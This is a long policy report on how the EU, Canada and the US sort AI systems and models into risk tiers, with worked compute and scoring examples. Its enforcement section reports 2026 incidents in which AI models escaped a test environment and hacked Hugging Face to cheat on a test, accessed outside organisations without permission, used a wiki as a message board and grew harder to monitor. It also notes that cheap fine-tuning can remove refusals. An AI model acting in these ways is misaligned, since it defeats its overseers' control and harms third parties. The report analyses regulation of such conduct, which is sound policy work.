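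The Commission published guidelines on these duties in July 2026. *La Comisión publica directrices sobre las obligaciones de transparencia para los proveedores* (Piñeiro, 2026) reported that the guidelines are meant to help people recognise when they are interacting with AI. The duties have applied since 2 August 2026, although providers whose generators were already on the market had until 2 December to start marking their output.

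A system can be subject to both the high-risk duties and the transparency duties, although the Commission's pyramid of four levels suggests that each system belongs to only one. For example, a chatbot that interviews applicants and scores their answers is high-risk, and its provider must also make sure that the applicants know they are talking to a machine.

Everything else is minimal risk, and the Commission says most AI systems pose little or no risk. The provider of a spam filter, for example, needs no risk assessment or registration. It must still take measures to support its staff's understanding of AI. The Digital Omnibus softened this general duty, so companies don't have to guarantee any particular level of knowledge.

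### The postponement of 2026

The duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for the uses in Annex III and a year later for products. The Digital Omnibus postponed them to 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and 2 August 2028 for products, because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. It did not change the list in Annex III or the conditions of Article 6(3), so the recruitment tool keeps its classification, although its paperwork changed.

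The delay has a lasting effect on some products because a system on the market before the new date comes under the high-risk duties only if its design later changes significantly. The Digital Omnibus applies this rule to each type of system rather than each copy, so a provider that lawfully sells one copy before the date can keep selling the same design. A ranking tool launched in November 2027 could be sold to new employers for years without meeting the requirements, while a competitor's tool launched a month or two later would have to meet them all. Providers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the design has not changed.

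This gives suppliers a reason to launch early and then avoid changing the design. Software companies usually update their products often, which should limit the problem, but how much depends on what counts as a significant change. Replacing the language model inside a ranking tool probably would count, while new scoring instructions might not, even if they changed which applicants succeeded.

### How hard the classification is

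An early test suggested that companies would struggle to classify their systems. *AI Act: Risk Classification of AI Systems from a Practical Perspective*, published in 2023 by appliedAI, a German organisation that promotes the use of AI in business, applied a draft of the Act to 106 systems from ordinary business functions. It classified 18% as high-risk and 42% as low-risk, and left the other 40% as unclear. Many of the unclear cases concerned employment, critical infrastructure, law enforcement or product safety. Between 18% and 58% of the sample could therefore have been high-risk, while the Commission had expected 5% to 15% of systems to be high-risk.

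The sample did not represent all AI in Europe, so the percentages are weak evidence of how many systems the Act covers. The draft also lacked the four conditions in the current Article 6(3). Those conditions settle some cases, such as the CV database, but they require a provider to judge whether its product materially influences a decision, which can be as hard as the original question.

On 19 May 2026, the Commission published draft guidelines meant to remove such doubts. They had been due by 2 February, as Bollard, King and colleagues (2026) noted in *High Risk AI System Guidance Published*. The part on Annex III alone runs to nearly 150 pages. The Commission extended its consultation to 23 July and planned to adopt a final version by the end of the year, according to *EU AI Act High Risk Classification 2026*, a guide by Secure Privacy, which sells compliance software. The final version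 will not bind the courts.

In its draft, the Commission confuses two of the conditions for exemption, which shows how close together they are. It exempts the CV database as a "narrow procedural task" but cites the condition for preparatory tasks. The mistake doesn't change the result, since meeting one condition is enough, but a provider has to record which condition it relies on and why.

General-purpose models make the boundaries between tiers harder to maintain. The Commission would exempt a tool that uses a recruiter's list of tasks and qualifications to write a job description. A tool that chooses the qualifications itself from a general description of the job is high-risk, because its choice affects who can apply successfully. With a language model, a single sentence in the recruiter's request may determine which case applies. The provider would have to predict or restrict what its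 customers type.

The sorting may still work in most cases. A junk-mail filter is clearly minimal-risk, and a tool that ranks applicants is clearly high-risk. The hardest products to classify are those that assist a decision without making it, as many office products built on language models do.

### Canada's impact score

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making covers systems that make or support administrative decisions in the federal government, such as whether a person qualifies for a benefit. It does not bind private companies. The department responsible for a system must complete the questionnaire described in the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* when it starts designing the system and again before putting it into service. The department must also publish the final result.

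The version of May 2026 has 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation. The risk questions produce a raw impact score of up to 169 points:

| Risk area | Questions | Maximum points |
|---|---:|---:|
| Project | 10 | 22 |
| System | 9 | 17 |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 |
| Decision | 1 | 8 |
| Impact | 20 | 52 |
| Data | 16 | 55 |
| Total | 65 | 169 |

The mitigation questions cover consultation, data quality, privacy and fair procedure, including audit trails and ways to challenge a decision. They are worth up to 77 points. If a department earns at least 80% of these (62 points or more), it deducts 15% from the raw impact score. Otherwise it deducts nothing.

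Suppose a department plans a system that recommends whether to grant a disability benefit. It scores 12 points for the project, 8 for the system, 9 for the algorithm, 6 for the decision, 30 for impact and 25 for data, which makes 90. Taking the percentage of the 169-point maximum:

90 ÷ 169 = 53%

That is Level III, or high impact, which covers 51% to 75%. If the department also scores 62 points for mitigation, the deduction applies:

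90 × 0.85 = 76.5

76.5 ÷ 169 = 45%

The system is now at Level II, moderate impact, which covers scores from 26% to 50%. With 61 mitigation points, it would have stayed at Level III. Level I, little or no impact, ends at 25%, and Level IV, very high impact, begins at 76%.

The level determines what the department must do. The current tool still ties the type of peer review and the extent of human involvement to it. As Canada first issued the directive in 2019, the main differences were these:

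| Level | Outside review | Who may make the final decision | Approval needed to operate |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | None | The system | None |
| II | At least one expert review or equivalent | The system | None |
| III | At least one expert review or equivalent | A person | Head of the department |
| IV | Normally two expert reviews | A person | Treasury Board |

The 2019 directive also required fuller explanations at higher levels. At Level I, a general description of common decisions was enough. At Level II, people whose claims failed could ask for an explanation, and at Levels III and IV they received one with the decision.

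Under those rules, the department in the example could earn the single mitigation point by improving its privacy measures or consulting more widely, and would then no longer need a person to make the final decision on a claim. It is reasonable to reward precautions, but privacy measures and consultation do not substitute for a human decision. In the EU, a provider's precautions do not lower the tier of a system that ranks applicants.

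Another oddity of the weights is that data carries slightly more points than impact on people and the environment. Because the score is a sum, modest answers in several areas can also offset a severe one. A system with the maximum for both impact and decision would have 60 points from those areas, or 36% of the total, and would reach only Level II if it scored nothing elsewhere. In practice this is unlikely, because such a system would also score points for its data and its risk profile.

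Officials who do not know the answer to a question must choose the option with the lowest score. This is cautious for the mitigation questions, because a department gets no credit for a safeguard it cannot confirm. But on the risk questions, a department that has not found out whom its system might harm gets a lower impact score than one that has. The second assessment, before the system goes into service, should correct some of these underestimates.

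The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for a system that helps manage employment insurance work gave a low raw impact score of 30 and a mitigation score of 29. The assessment was completed under an older version of the tool. The system was at Level I and needed no peer review or public notice. On the current scale, 30 points would be 18%, which is also Level I.

Canada's method suits a government that assesses its own projects, because the department knows the decision, the data and the people affected. A company selling a general product to thousands of employers could not answer many of the method's questions. The EU's list is easier to apply to such a product, but it cannot distinguish a tool that ranks applicants for a summer job from one that controls entry to a profession.

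### High-impact AI in US agencies

The US government also classifies its agencies' own uses. Under M-25-21, an April 2025 memorandum from the Office of Management and Budget, AI is "high-impact" when its output is a principal basis for decisions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on people's rights or safety, whether or not a person oversees the decision. Agencies must then test the system, assess its impact and monitor it, much as in Canada, but the category has a single threshold instead of Canada's four scored levels. Unlike the EU's high-risk tier and South Korea's similar tier for high-impact AI, it places no duties on private employers.

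## Tiers for general-purpose models in the European Union

The EU's AI Act assigns uses of AI to tiers based on the purpose a provider states, but a model like GPT-4 has no particular purpose. The Act therefore has a second set of tiers for models. The lower tier covers general-purpose models, whose providers' main duty is to document them. The upper tier covers general-purpose models "with systemic risk", the EU's term for large-scale risk specific to the most capable models. Providers of these models must also test them, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. Legislators added the model tiers late, after a dispute that put the whole law in doubt.

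### Why the list of uses did not fit

The European Commission's April 2021 proposal for the AI Act regulated systems by their intended purpose and placed no separate duties on companies that provided general-purpose models. A company selling software that ranked job applicants would have had to test and document it, but the company supplying the underlying language model would have had no such duties, even if the software was little more than that model with a page of instructions.

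Extending the list of high-risk uses to cover general-purpose models would not have helped much. If a model counted as high-risk whenever somebody could put it to a high-risk use, nearly every capable language model would have qualified. Its provider would then have had to show that it performed well in recruitment, border control and exam marking, without knowing anything about the particular employer, border or school. Never classifying models as high-risk would have put the whole burden on the firms that built products with them, which usually cannot correct a model's faults.

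A list of uses, such as the one in Annex III, also fails to address some harms, because the people who cause them won't register what they are doing. For example, someone might ask a chatbot for help breaking into a hospital's network. The company that trained the model can at least test whether it gives such help and train it to refuse.

### The negotiations of 2022 and 2023

The member states, meeting in the Council, agreed their position on 6 December 2022, six days after OpenAI released ChatGPT. The European Parliament agreed its own in June 2023, when the chatbot was already famous. The proposals differed over which models to cover and how strictly:

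| Proposal | Models covered | Duties |
|---|---|---|
| Commission, April 2021 | None as such | None for the model |
| Council, December 2022 | General-purpose systems that someone might put to a high-risk use | High-risk duties, which the Commission would adapt later |
| Parliament, June 2023 | All foundation models | Risk reduction, data governance, documentation and registration |
| Spanish presidency of the Council, October 2023 | All foundation models, with stricter tiers for "very capable" models and for systems with very many users | Rising with the tier |
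| France, Germany and Italy, November 2023 | Foundation models | Codes of conduct, at first without sanctions |
| Final agreement, December 2023 | General-purpose models, with an upper tier for systemic risk | Documentation for all, safety duties for the upper tier |

The Council's version would have exempted a provider that excluded every high-risk use in its instructions. Parliament's version had no such exemption, but it imposed much the same duties for a university's modest language model as for GPT-4. Spain, which was chairing the Council's side of the talks, tried to solve this problem by sorting models into tiers.

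France, Germany and Italy objected to the tiers in November 2023, and the talks stalled. In a joint paper, they argued that the Act was meant to regulate applications of AI, because the risk lay in how AI was used, not in the technology itself. They proposed "mandatory self-regulation", under which developers would publish a description of each model, covering its abilities and limits, and follow a code of conduct. The EU would consider sanctions only if companies broke the code repeatedly. France and Germany also did not want to impose heavy legal costs on their own developers, Mistral and Aleph Alpha, which were trying to catch up with American companies and did not yet have much revenue.

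The three governments had a point about consistency, since the law regulated AI according to its purpose and was about to add rules for models with no specific purpose. But their alternative left the recruitment firm in the same position as in 2021. If the model it bought had learned a bias in training, a published description might reveal it but would not oblige anyone to correct it. A code without sanctions also works only if the companies that most need it choose to comply.

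Negotiators reached agreement on 8 December 2023, after three days of talks. They kept the tiers but made the lower one's requirements much lighter than Parliament had wanted, and they kept codes of practice as a way to show compliance with binding duties. The upper tier began at 10^25 FLOP of training compute, which the Commission said at the time covered GPT-4 and probably Google's Gemini. Mistral's models were well below that threshold, which must have made the compromise easier for France to accept.

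### Whether a model is general-purpose

Article 3(63), which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 51* reproduces, defines a general-purpose model by what it can do, regardless of how the provider sells it. The model must display "significant generality", be able to perform a wide range of distinct tasks competently, and be suitable for building into many different systems or applications. The definition mentions self-supervised training on large amounts of data, where a model learns by predicting parts of its own training material, but only as an example. It excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market, an exception that became important in 2026.

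None of these terms has a number attached. The Commission supplied one in its guidelines of July 2025. A model is probably general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, as text or audio, or make images or video from text. The European Commission explains the figure as typical of models with a billion parameters trained on large datasets. The rule of thumb for training compute gives an idea of how large:

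10^23 ÷ (6 × 10^9) ≈ 17 × 10^12 tokens

A billion-parameter model therefore reaches the threshold after training on about 17 trillion tokens, slightly more than Meta used for its largest Llama 3 model. Many models of that size will have been trained on less text and will fall below the threshold.

A model trained with less than the guideline's 10^23 FLOP can still be general-purpose, because the guideline is only an indication. For example, a model that took 6 × 10^22 FLOP counts if it summarises, translates, answers questions and writes code competently. The Commission would not treat a speech-transcription model that took 10^24 FLOP as general-purpose, even though it meets both parts of the criterion by generating text and exceeding the compute guideline tenfold. The model only turns speech into writing, which is one task however many people or languages it serves.

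The output condition affects which models qualify more than a reader might expect from the compute threshold. Most models trained with 10^23 FLOP are expensive enough that their developers wanted them to be widely useful, and a model that writes text or draws pictures on request can usually serve many purposes. A large weather-forecasting model generates neither text nor pictures, so it fails the criterion whatever its size.

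Under the Act, only a general-purpose model can count as having systemic risk, so a narrow model that designs viruses falls outside both tiers, however dangerous it is. The Act might still cover a system built on such a model, but only if the system's use is on one of the Act's lists.

### Whether it carries systemic risk

Article 51 puts a general-purpose model in the upper tier if an assessment using suitable technical tools and benchmarks finds that it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. The Commission can also place a model in this tier by deciding that its capabilities or impact are equivalent to these.

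Under the first route, the Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities when its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The Act's recitals partly settle which operations count by including pre-training, fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data, which is training material produced by another model. If a developer used 9 × 10^24 FLOP for pre-training and another 1.1 × 10^24 to train the model to reason, the total would be 1.01 × 10^25, and the presumption would apply.

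The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model's crossing the line, or of its becoming known that the model will cross it. The second condition can bite early. Suppose a developer plans to train a model with 300 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens:

6 × (300 × 10^9) × (10 × 10^12) = 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP

A developer can estimate a model's training compute before training starts, so the Commission may learn of the model months before anyone can test it.

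In its notification, the provider can try to rebut the presumption by arguing that the model does not match the most advanced ones despite the compute, perhaps because the training went badly, or that it poses no systemic risk for another reason. If the European Commission accepts the argument, the duties end when the provider is told of the decision. If it refuses, it treats the duties as having applied since the model reached the compute threshold. A developer that submits a weak rebuttal and waits for the reply before testing its model would therefore be in breach the whole time.

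Rebuttal matters more each year because the Act defines high-impact capabilities relative to the leading models of the day, as the British summit did with frontier AI, but the threshold for presuming them stays at 10^25 FLOP until somebody changes it. Meta's largest Llama 3 model, at 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, is still presumed to have high-impact capabilities although newer models are far ahead of it. Meta could reasonably argue that the model no longer matches the most advanced ones, but a provider could make the same argument about an old model that was still dangerous.

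The second way into the tier is for models that the number misses. The Commission can designate a model on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel of independent experts. It has to consider the criteria in Annex XIII:

- the number of parameters;
- the quality or size of the training data;
- training compute, or stand-ins such as cost, time and energy;
- the kinds of input and output, including specialised ones such as biological sequences;
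- test results, including how many tasks the model can do without more training, how autonomous it is and what tools it can use;
- its reach in the EU market, with a presumption of high impact at 10,000 registered business users in the EU;
- the number of registered end-users.

The annex assigns no weights to its criteria, so officials must use their judgment when a model ranks high on one and low on another. Canada's questionnaire is meant to remove this kind of discretion. Discretion seems more defensible here, since designation is for models that the compute threshold misclassifies. A likely candidate is a small model that has learned from a much larger one. A provider can ask the Commission to reconsider a designation once six months have passed since the decision.

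### When a modifier becomes a provider

The European Commission's guidelines treat a company that modifies a general-purpose model as the provider of a new model only if the modification uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original. Thousands of companies train finished models further, for example on legal documents or medical notes. If each of them became a provider, most would face duties they could not carry out, because they know little about the original training.

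For the Llama 3 model with 70 billion parameters, which took 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, the line is:

6.3 × 10^24 ÷ 3 = 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP

A law firm's supplier might train that model on another billion tokens of contracts:

6 × (70 × 10^9) × 10^9 = 4.2 × 10^20 FLOP

That is one five-thousandth of the amount needed. To become a provider, the supplier would have to train the model on about five trillion more tokens, a third of the amount used in its original training. Even then, the European Commission would ask the supplier to document only its own changes and the new training data. If the original developer keeps the model's training compute secret and the modifier cannot estimate it, the guidelines instead set the cutoff at a third of the relevant threshold, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for a model with systemic risk.

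The rule spares small firms, but the compute used for a modification is a poor measure of its effect. Further training on a hundred or so examples can remove a model's tendency to refuse dangerous requests, at a cost closer to that of a laptop than a data centre. Whoever does this uses far less than a third of the original compute, so they take on none of a provider's duties under the model tiers. If the model is open-weight, the original provider cannot prevent the change either, and can only anticipate it in its risk assessment.

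The threshold also works poorly for successive modifications. If three companies in turn each add 30% of the original model's training compute, the final model has used nearly twice as much compute as the original, but no single company has crossed the threshold.

### The duties of each tier

Every provider of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation for the authorities, give the firms that build on the model the information they need, have a policy for respecting copyright, and publish a summary of the training data. Providers based outside the EU must also appoint a representative there. Providers of open-source models are exempt from the documentation duties and from appointing a representative if they make no money from the licence and publish the parameters. This exemption does not apply in the upper tier, where providers must also evaluate the model, including by trying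 to make it misbehave, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents without undue delay, and protect the model and its hardware from theft. Systemic risks include help with chemical or biological attacks, cyber-attacks, harmful manipulation, threats to fundamental rights and loss of control, according to EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026). Providers can show that they meet their duties by following a code of practice or in some other way.

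### Measures closer to the legal text

The Act classifies models by generality, capabilities and reach, but the thresholds are based on the amount of computation used in training. In 2025 the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house science service, published studies on how to measure the legal concepts more directly.

Generality is difficult to measure by counting tasks, because translating between fifty languages might be one task or more than two thousand. The Centre instead annotates test questions by how much they demand in each of four cognitive domains. A model is general if it can handle demanding questions in all four domains, and narrow if it can do so in only one, however many questions it answers there. The transcription model would have a quite different profile from a chatbot with the same training compute. Officials would still have to choose the level at which generality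 becomes "significant", and tests that use written questions may suit language models better than image generators.

A second study examined how to identify high-impact capabilities. Any test for them needs a reference group, because the law compares each model with the most advanced ones. The choice of group can decide the outcome. If officials compare a new model only with the best performer, almost nothing but the leader qualifies, whereas a comparison with the ten best can admit a model clearly weaker than the ones that worry people.

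For modified models, the Centre proposed looking at whether behaviour has changed enough to make the result a new model. This addresses the main fault of the one-third rule. A modification that removed refusals using little compute would count as a large change in behaviour, while one that used a lot of compute only to update the model's knowledge of the news might count as a small one. But the approach is much harder to administer. A company can work out its compute before it begins, but it would have to finish the modification and run the tests to learn whether it had become a provider. The result might depend on which questions the tests included.

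The Centre's work on reach examined how to count users. Annex XIII refers to registered users, but many people use a model through another company's product and have never registered with the model's developer. A hospital may have one business account through which four thousand nurses use the model every day. The developer of an open-weight model may have only download figures, which count people who never ran the model and omit everyone who got a copy elsewhere.

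The EU already classifies online services by reach. Its Digital Services Act puts extra duties on platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, and *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission has designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine. Counting users works for a service with one operator and one point of access, but it doesn't measure capability. A mediocre model built into a popular phone could reach more people than the most dangerous model in the world. Reach seems useful mainly for judging how far a fault would spread, and less useful for finding models that could help an attacker, who needs only one account.

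The Commission's guidelines rely on compute alone to assess both generality and modification. This is understandable, since companies have to know their duties in advance. The law leaves room for other indicators later.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties for new models began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not fine anyone for breaching them during the first year. Models already on the market by that date, such as Meta's Llama 3 family, have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

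On 2 August 2026 the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, gained its enforcement powers. It can demand documents, test models or have others test them, and order a provider to reduce a risk. Cornelißen (2026) explains in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that the office can also restrict a model in the EU or have it withdrawn or recalled, normally after a dialogue in which the provider may offer commitments. Providers face fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for breaching their duties or giving misleading answers.

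The first formal requests for information, titled "Simple request for information", went out on 24 August, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. More than 30 companies had to explain how they complied with copyright rules. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* that some developers of the most advanced models received questions about safety. The Commission asked how they protected their models from theft by people or by AI, how much access they gave outside evaluators, and how they monitored use after release. Virkkunen did not name the recipients and said that some providers had received no request because the Commission was already in close contact with them.

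OpenAI and Anthropic came under more specific scrutiny because of incidents that summer. In July, two OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models, to cheat on the test they were taking. One was Sol, OpenAI's flagship (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). An Anthropic model gained access to three outside organisations without permission. The AI Office asked both companies for information after finding the documents they had volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays reporting by Euronews. By late November the Commission had also asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed. It also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor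 (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

It is unclear whether the Act applies to these incidents, and Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised this doubt in October. The incidents happened during tests, and the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models in development that have not yet reached the market. On a strict reading, a model could do its worst damage in the laboratory, before it legally counts as a general-purpose model.

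The exception ends when a model reaches the market, so it would not cover Sol if Sol was already on sale in the EU when it attacked Hugging Face. The duty to assess systemic risk also extends to risks that arise from a model's development. And a model can reach the market without a public release. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) argues that companies cannot assume that a model they keep in-house is out of scope. The Commission's guidelines support this for a model that a company uses internally for work essential to a product it sells to others. A model that writes most of the code for a company's public chatbot might therefore count as being on the market. A model that has only been tested probably would not, and the exception would then cover the models that outsiders know least about.

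Outsiders also can't easily tell which models are in the upper tier. The Act requires the Commission to publish a list and keep it current, but the Commission does not appear to have done so or to have announced any designation under Annex XIII. The AI Office evidently has a working list, since Mätzler reports that providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their duties. According to Cornelißen, OpenAI has filed an incident report after its agents used a wiki in Graz as a message board. The duty to report such incidents applies only to the upper tier, so OpenAI apparently accepts that at least one of its models belongs there. For models near the threshold, or from developers that say little about their training, outsiders can only guess the tier from estimates of the compute used.

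The AI Office faces a similar problem. An open letter from The Future Society and other groups, summarised by Uuk, complained that the strictest duties depend on what providers report about themselves, including how much compute they used. A provider that calculates 8 × 10^24 FLOP from its model's size might get 1.1 × 10^25 from its hardware, and has an obvious reason to prefer the first figure, which is below the 10^25 threshold. To check, officials would need hardware records and staff who can read them. According to Stan, the unit responsible for evaluations had 36 people in July, and according to Uuk, the AI Office's safety unit had about 40 by October.

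The Commission can change the 10^25 threshold without a new law by adopting a delegated act, which takes effect unless Parliament or the Council objects within a few months. Article 51 requires it to do so when progress in algorithms or hardware makes the figure out of date. It does not appear to have used this power yet. The British plan for dynamic thresholds left open whether to raise or lower the number, but the Act's definition favours raising it because it is based on the most advanced models of the day. The Commission could still designate a small model that turns out to be as capable as the leading ones.

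## United States federal orders from 2023 to 2026

In October 2023, the US government adopted a compute threshold of 10^26 FLOP, ten times the one the EU settled on a few weeks later. It has since dropped the threshold. Under a June 2026 order, a model enters the federal class for the most capable models by passing a classified test of cyber capability, meaning skill at tasks such as finding and exploiting software flaws. Different presidents created the 2023 and 2026 classes by executive order, and Congress has not legislated for either. Executive orders direct federal agencies, and a later president can revoke them.

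### Dual-use foundation models

President Biden signed *Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023) on 30 October 2023. Companies had to report to the government if they were developing a "dual-use foundation model" or showed an intent to develop one. The reports covered training plans, the protection of the model's parameters and the results of safety tests. The definition had four parts, and a model had to meet them all:

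- Its developer trained it on broad data, generally by self-supervision.
- It had at least tens of billions of parameters.
- It was applicable across a wide range of contexts.
- It performed very well at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy, or public health or safety, or somebody could easily modify it to do so.

The order's examples of such tasks were helping non-experts obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, automatically finding and exploiting software flaws across many targets, and evading human control through deception.

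The definition combined the two scales of the British diagram, generality and potential harm, and added size. It excluded a model that led the field but could do nothing dangerous, although the British would have called it frontier AI. Because the definition did not compare models with one another, a dangerous model stayed in the class after better ones appeared.

Size was the weakest sign of danger, since a small model can learn a great deal from a larger one. A model with eight billion parameters that was very good at writing malicious software would have fallen outside the definition, however much damage it could do. But the size condition spared many small developers the harder question of whether their models were good at dangerous tasks.

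*Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* notes that, under the last condition, a model met the definition even if its developer had added technical safeguards to keep users from the dangerous abilities. A chatbot that refused to help make a nerve agent still counted if it could give real help after someone trained it to stop refusing. The EU's one-third rule does not cover such modifications, because they take little compute. A company could not be sure how officials would interpret "easily", "high levels of performance" or "serious risk".

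### The interim line of 10^26

The duty to report could begin before a model existed, when nobody could test it for dangerous performance. The order therefore required the Commerce Department to set technical conditions for reporting and update them regularly. Until the department set them, companies had to report any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, with a lower threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequences. The order counted integer as well as floating-point operations, presumably so that developers could not avoid reporting by training with integer arithmetic.

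The order does not explain the choice of 10^26, but the figure was high for its time. By the usual rule of thumb, a model with a trillion parameters would reach it after training on about 17 trillion tokens:

10^26 ÷ (6 × 10^12) ≈ 17 × 10^12 tokens

Meta's largest Llama 3 model, released the following year, used 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, about 38% of the threshold. *Legal Considerations* estimated in 2024 that training a model above the threshold would cost more than $100 million, so only a few companies could have reached it.

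The interim test used none of the full definition's four conditions. Developers had to report a general-purpose model if, and only if, its training used more than 10^26 operations. They could not argue, as they can in the EU, that a model above the threshold was harmless, and officials could not use the interim test to add a dangerous model below it. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model used 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, so its developer would not have had to report it even if it had proved very good at helping people build weapons, a capability the full definition covered. Including a harmless model mattered less, because the order required only reports.

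President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The 10^26 figure survived in state laws that adopted it.

### The 2025 export rule on model weights

On 13 January 2025, a week before Biden left office, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security published a rule that applied the same figure to exports. The rule covered advanced chips and the weights, or parameters, of closed models. A company would need a licence to export the weights of a closed model trained with more than 10^26 operations. The rule did not control weights that anyone could freely download, according to Akin Gump's *BIS Issues New Framework for AI Diffusion*.

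The rule also exempted a closed model that was no better than the best open-weight model. Guarding such a model's weights would have achieved little, since a foreign buyer could download something as good. Classification therefore depended on how much an export would add to what foreigners already had. If a Chinese developer published weights stronger than those of a controlled American model, the American model would leave the class, even though it was no less dangerous than before.

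Companies were to start complying with the AI diffusion rule on 15 May 2025. Days earlier, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and told officials not to enforce it, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* reports. The administration said the rule stifled American innovation.

### Section 3 of Order 14409

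The administration turned back to powerful models in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with exceptional hacking ability. On 2 June, President Trump signed *Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026). Section 3 gave agencies 60 days to create a new class, the "covered frontier model", and a procedure for handling models in it.

The agencies' first task was to build a classified benchmarking process to assess AI models' advanced cyber capabilities. They also had to set the threshold at which a model enters the class. The order leaves that determination to the Director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, after consulting the National Cyber Director and other officials. Agencies share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate".

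The second task was to design a voluntary framework for developers. Under the framework, a company can ask the government whether a model qualifies while it is still developing it. If the model qualifies, the company can give officials access up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", whom the company and the government then choose together. For example, a company that plans to release a model to a group of banks and power companies on 1 October and to the public on 1 November could give officials access from 1 September. The order sets no interval between the partners' access and the public's, so the public might wait much longer than 30 days.

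Section 3 ends with a disclaimer that nothing in it authorises a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement for new AI models. Just Security, a law and policy journal, argued that the president could not lawfully have created such a requirement without a statute. However, the disclaimer covers only "this section" and does not limit powers that other laws give the Commerce Department.

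The class differs from Biden's in almost every respect. The order sets no minimum size and does not require generality, so as worded it could cover a program that only finds software flaws. It considers only harm from hacking, so a model that was mediocre at hacking would fall outside the class even if it could help someone make a pathogen or was good at evading human control. The Congressional Research Service sees a shift from AI safety under Biden's order to security against threats such as cyber-attacks.

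Within its one field, the test measures something much closer to harm than training compute is. But developers can calculate compute before training, while they cannot calculate the test result. Because the threshold is secret, they may also be unable to tell whether a finished model crosses it.

Covered frontier models also gain new customers under the order. Section 2 tells agencies to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities obtain cyber-defence tools, including these models where appropriate. The government wants trusted defenders to have the models before attackers do.

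### The unpublished framework

The White House has not published the framework, which it said it had completed by the deadline. According to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on a draft. The order makes the benchmark classified but not the framework, and a White House official told Axios that the government did not have to share the framework with everyone just because it was unclassified. Officials showed the final text to selected companies in early August without letting them copy or photograph it.

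What outsiders know comes mainly from people at those meetings. Their account, in Axios' *Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026), differs from the order in several ways:

| | Text of Order 14409 | Framework as Axios reported it |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Advanced cyber capability above a classified threshold | State-of-the-art capability and a national security risk, neither clearly defined |
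| Open models | Not mentioned | Excluded |
| Officials in charge | The NSA Director determines the threshold | Officials from several offices review models |
| Stage of development | Developers may ask about models still in development | Officials encourage companies to share models close to release |

It is unclear how the reported definition relates to the classified threshold. "State of the art" suggests a comparison with rival models, as in the British definition of frontier AI, whereas a fixed score on a hacking test would not change as competitors improved. A source quoted in Axios' *Scoop: Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026) said that the government in effect tells companies they will know when they are making a new frontier model. That may be enough for OpenAI, which can contact the White House, but a smaller company that was not at the meetings has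 to guess whether its model qualifies.

The largest gap in the reported framework is its exclusion of open models, which nobody can recall after release. The framework covers only closed models, which a company can restrict or withdraw later, and it states that nothing in it restricts open models once they are released.

One argument for the exclusion is that the framework relies on companies' cooperation. Joseph Hoefer of Monument Advocacy, a lobbying firm, told Axios, in *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), that the framework "was never going to be the right tool" for the open models of Chinese companies such as Moonshot and Alibaba. Those companies have no reason to seek US government approval. This argument doesn't explain why an American company should not submit its open model before release. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, offered another explanation,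 that the administration seems to fear an oligopoly of closed developers more than Chinese competition.

During the 30-day review, a company would limit its own employees' access to the model, keep it in a high-security environment and log everyone who used it. The preference for nearly finished models means that officials test something close to what customers will receive, but it leaves a company little time to correct a serious fault before the planned release. In October, Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that the question of which models the framework covers was still unanswered.

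### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The government had restricted two models before the framework existed. Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to selected partners, who used it to defend their systems.

On 12 June, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before any foreign national used either model, inside or outside the United States. The order also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone.

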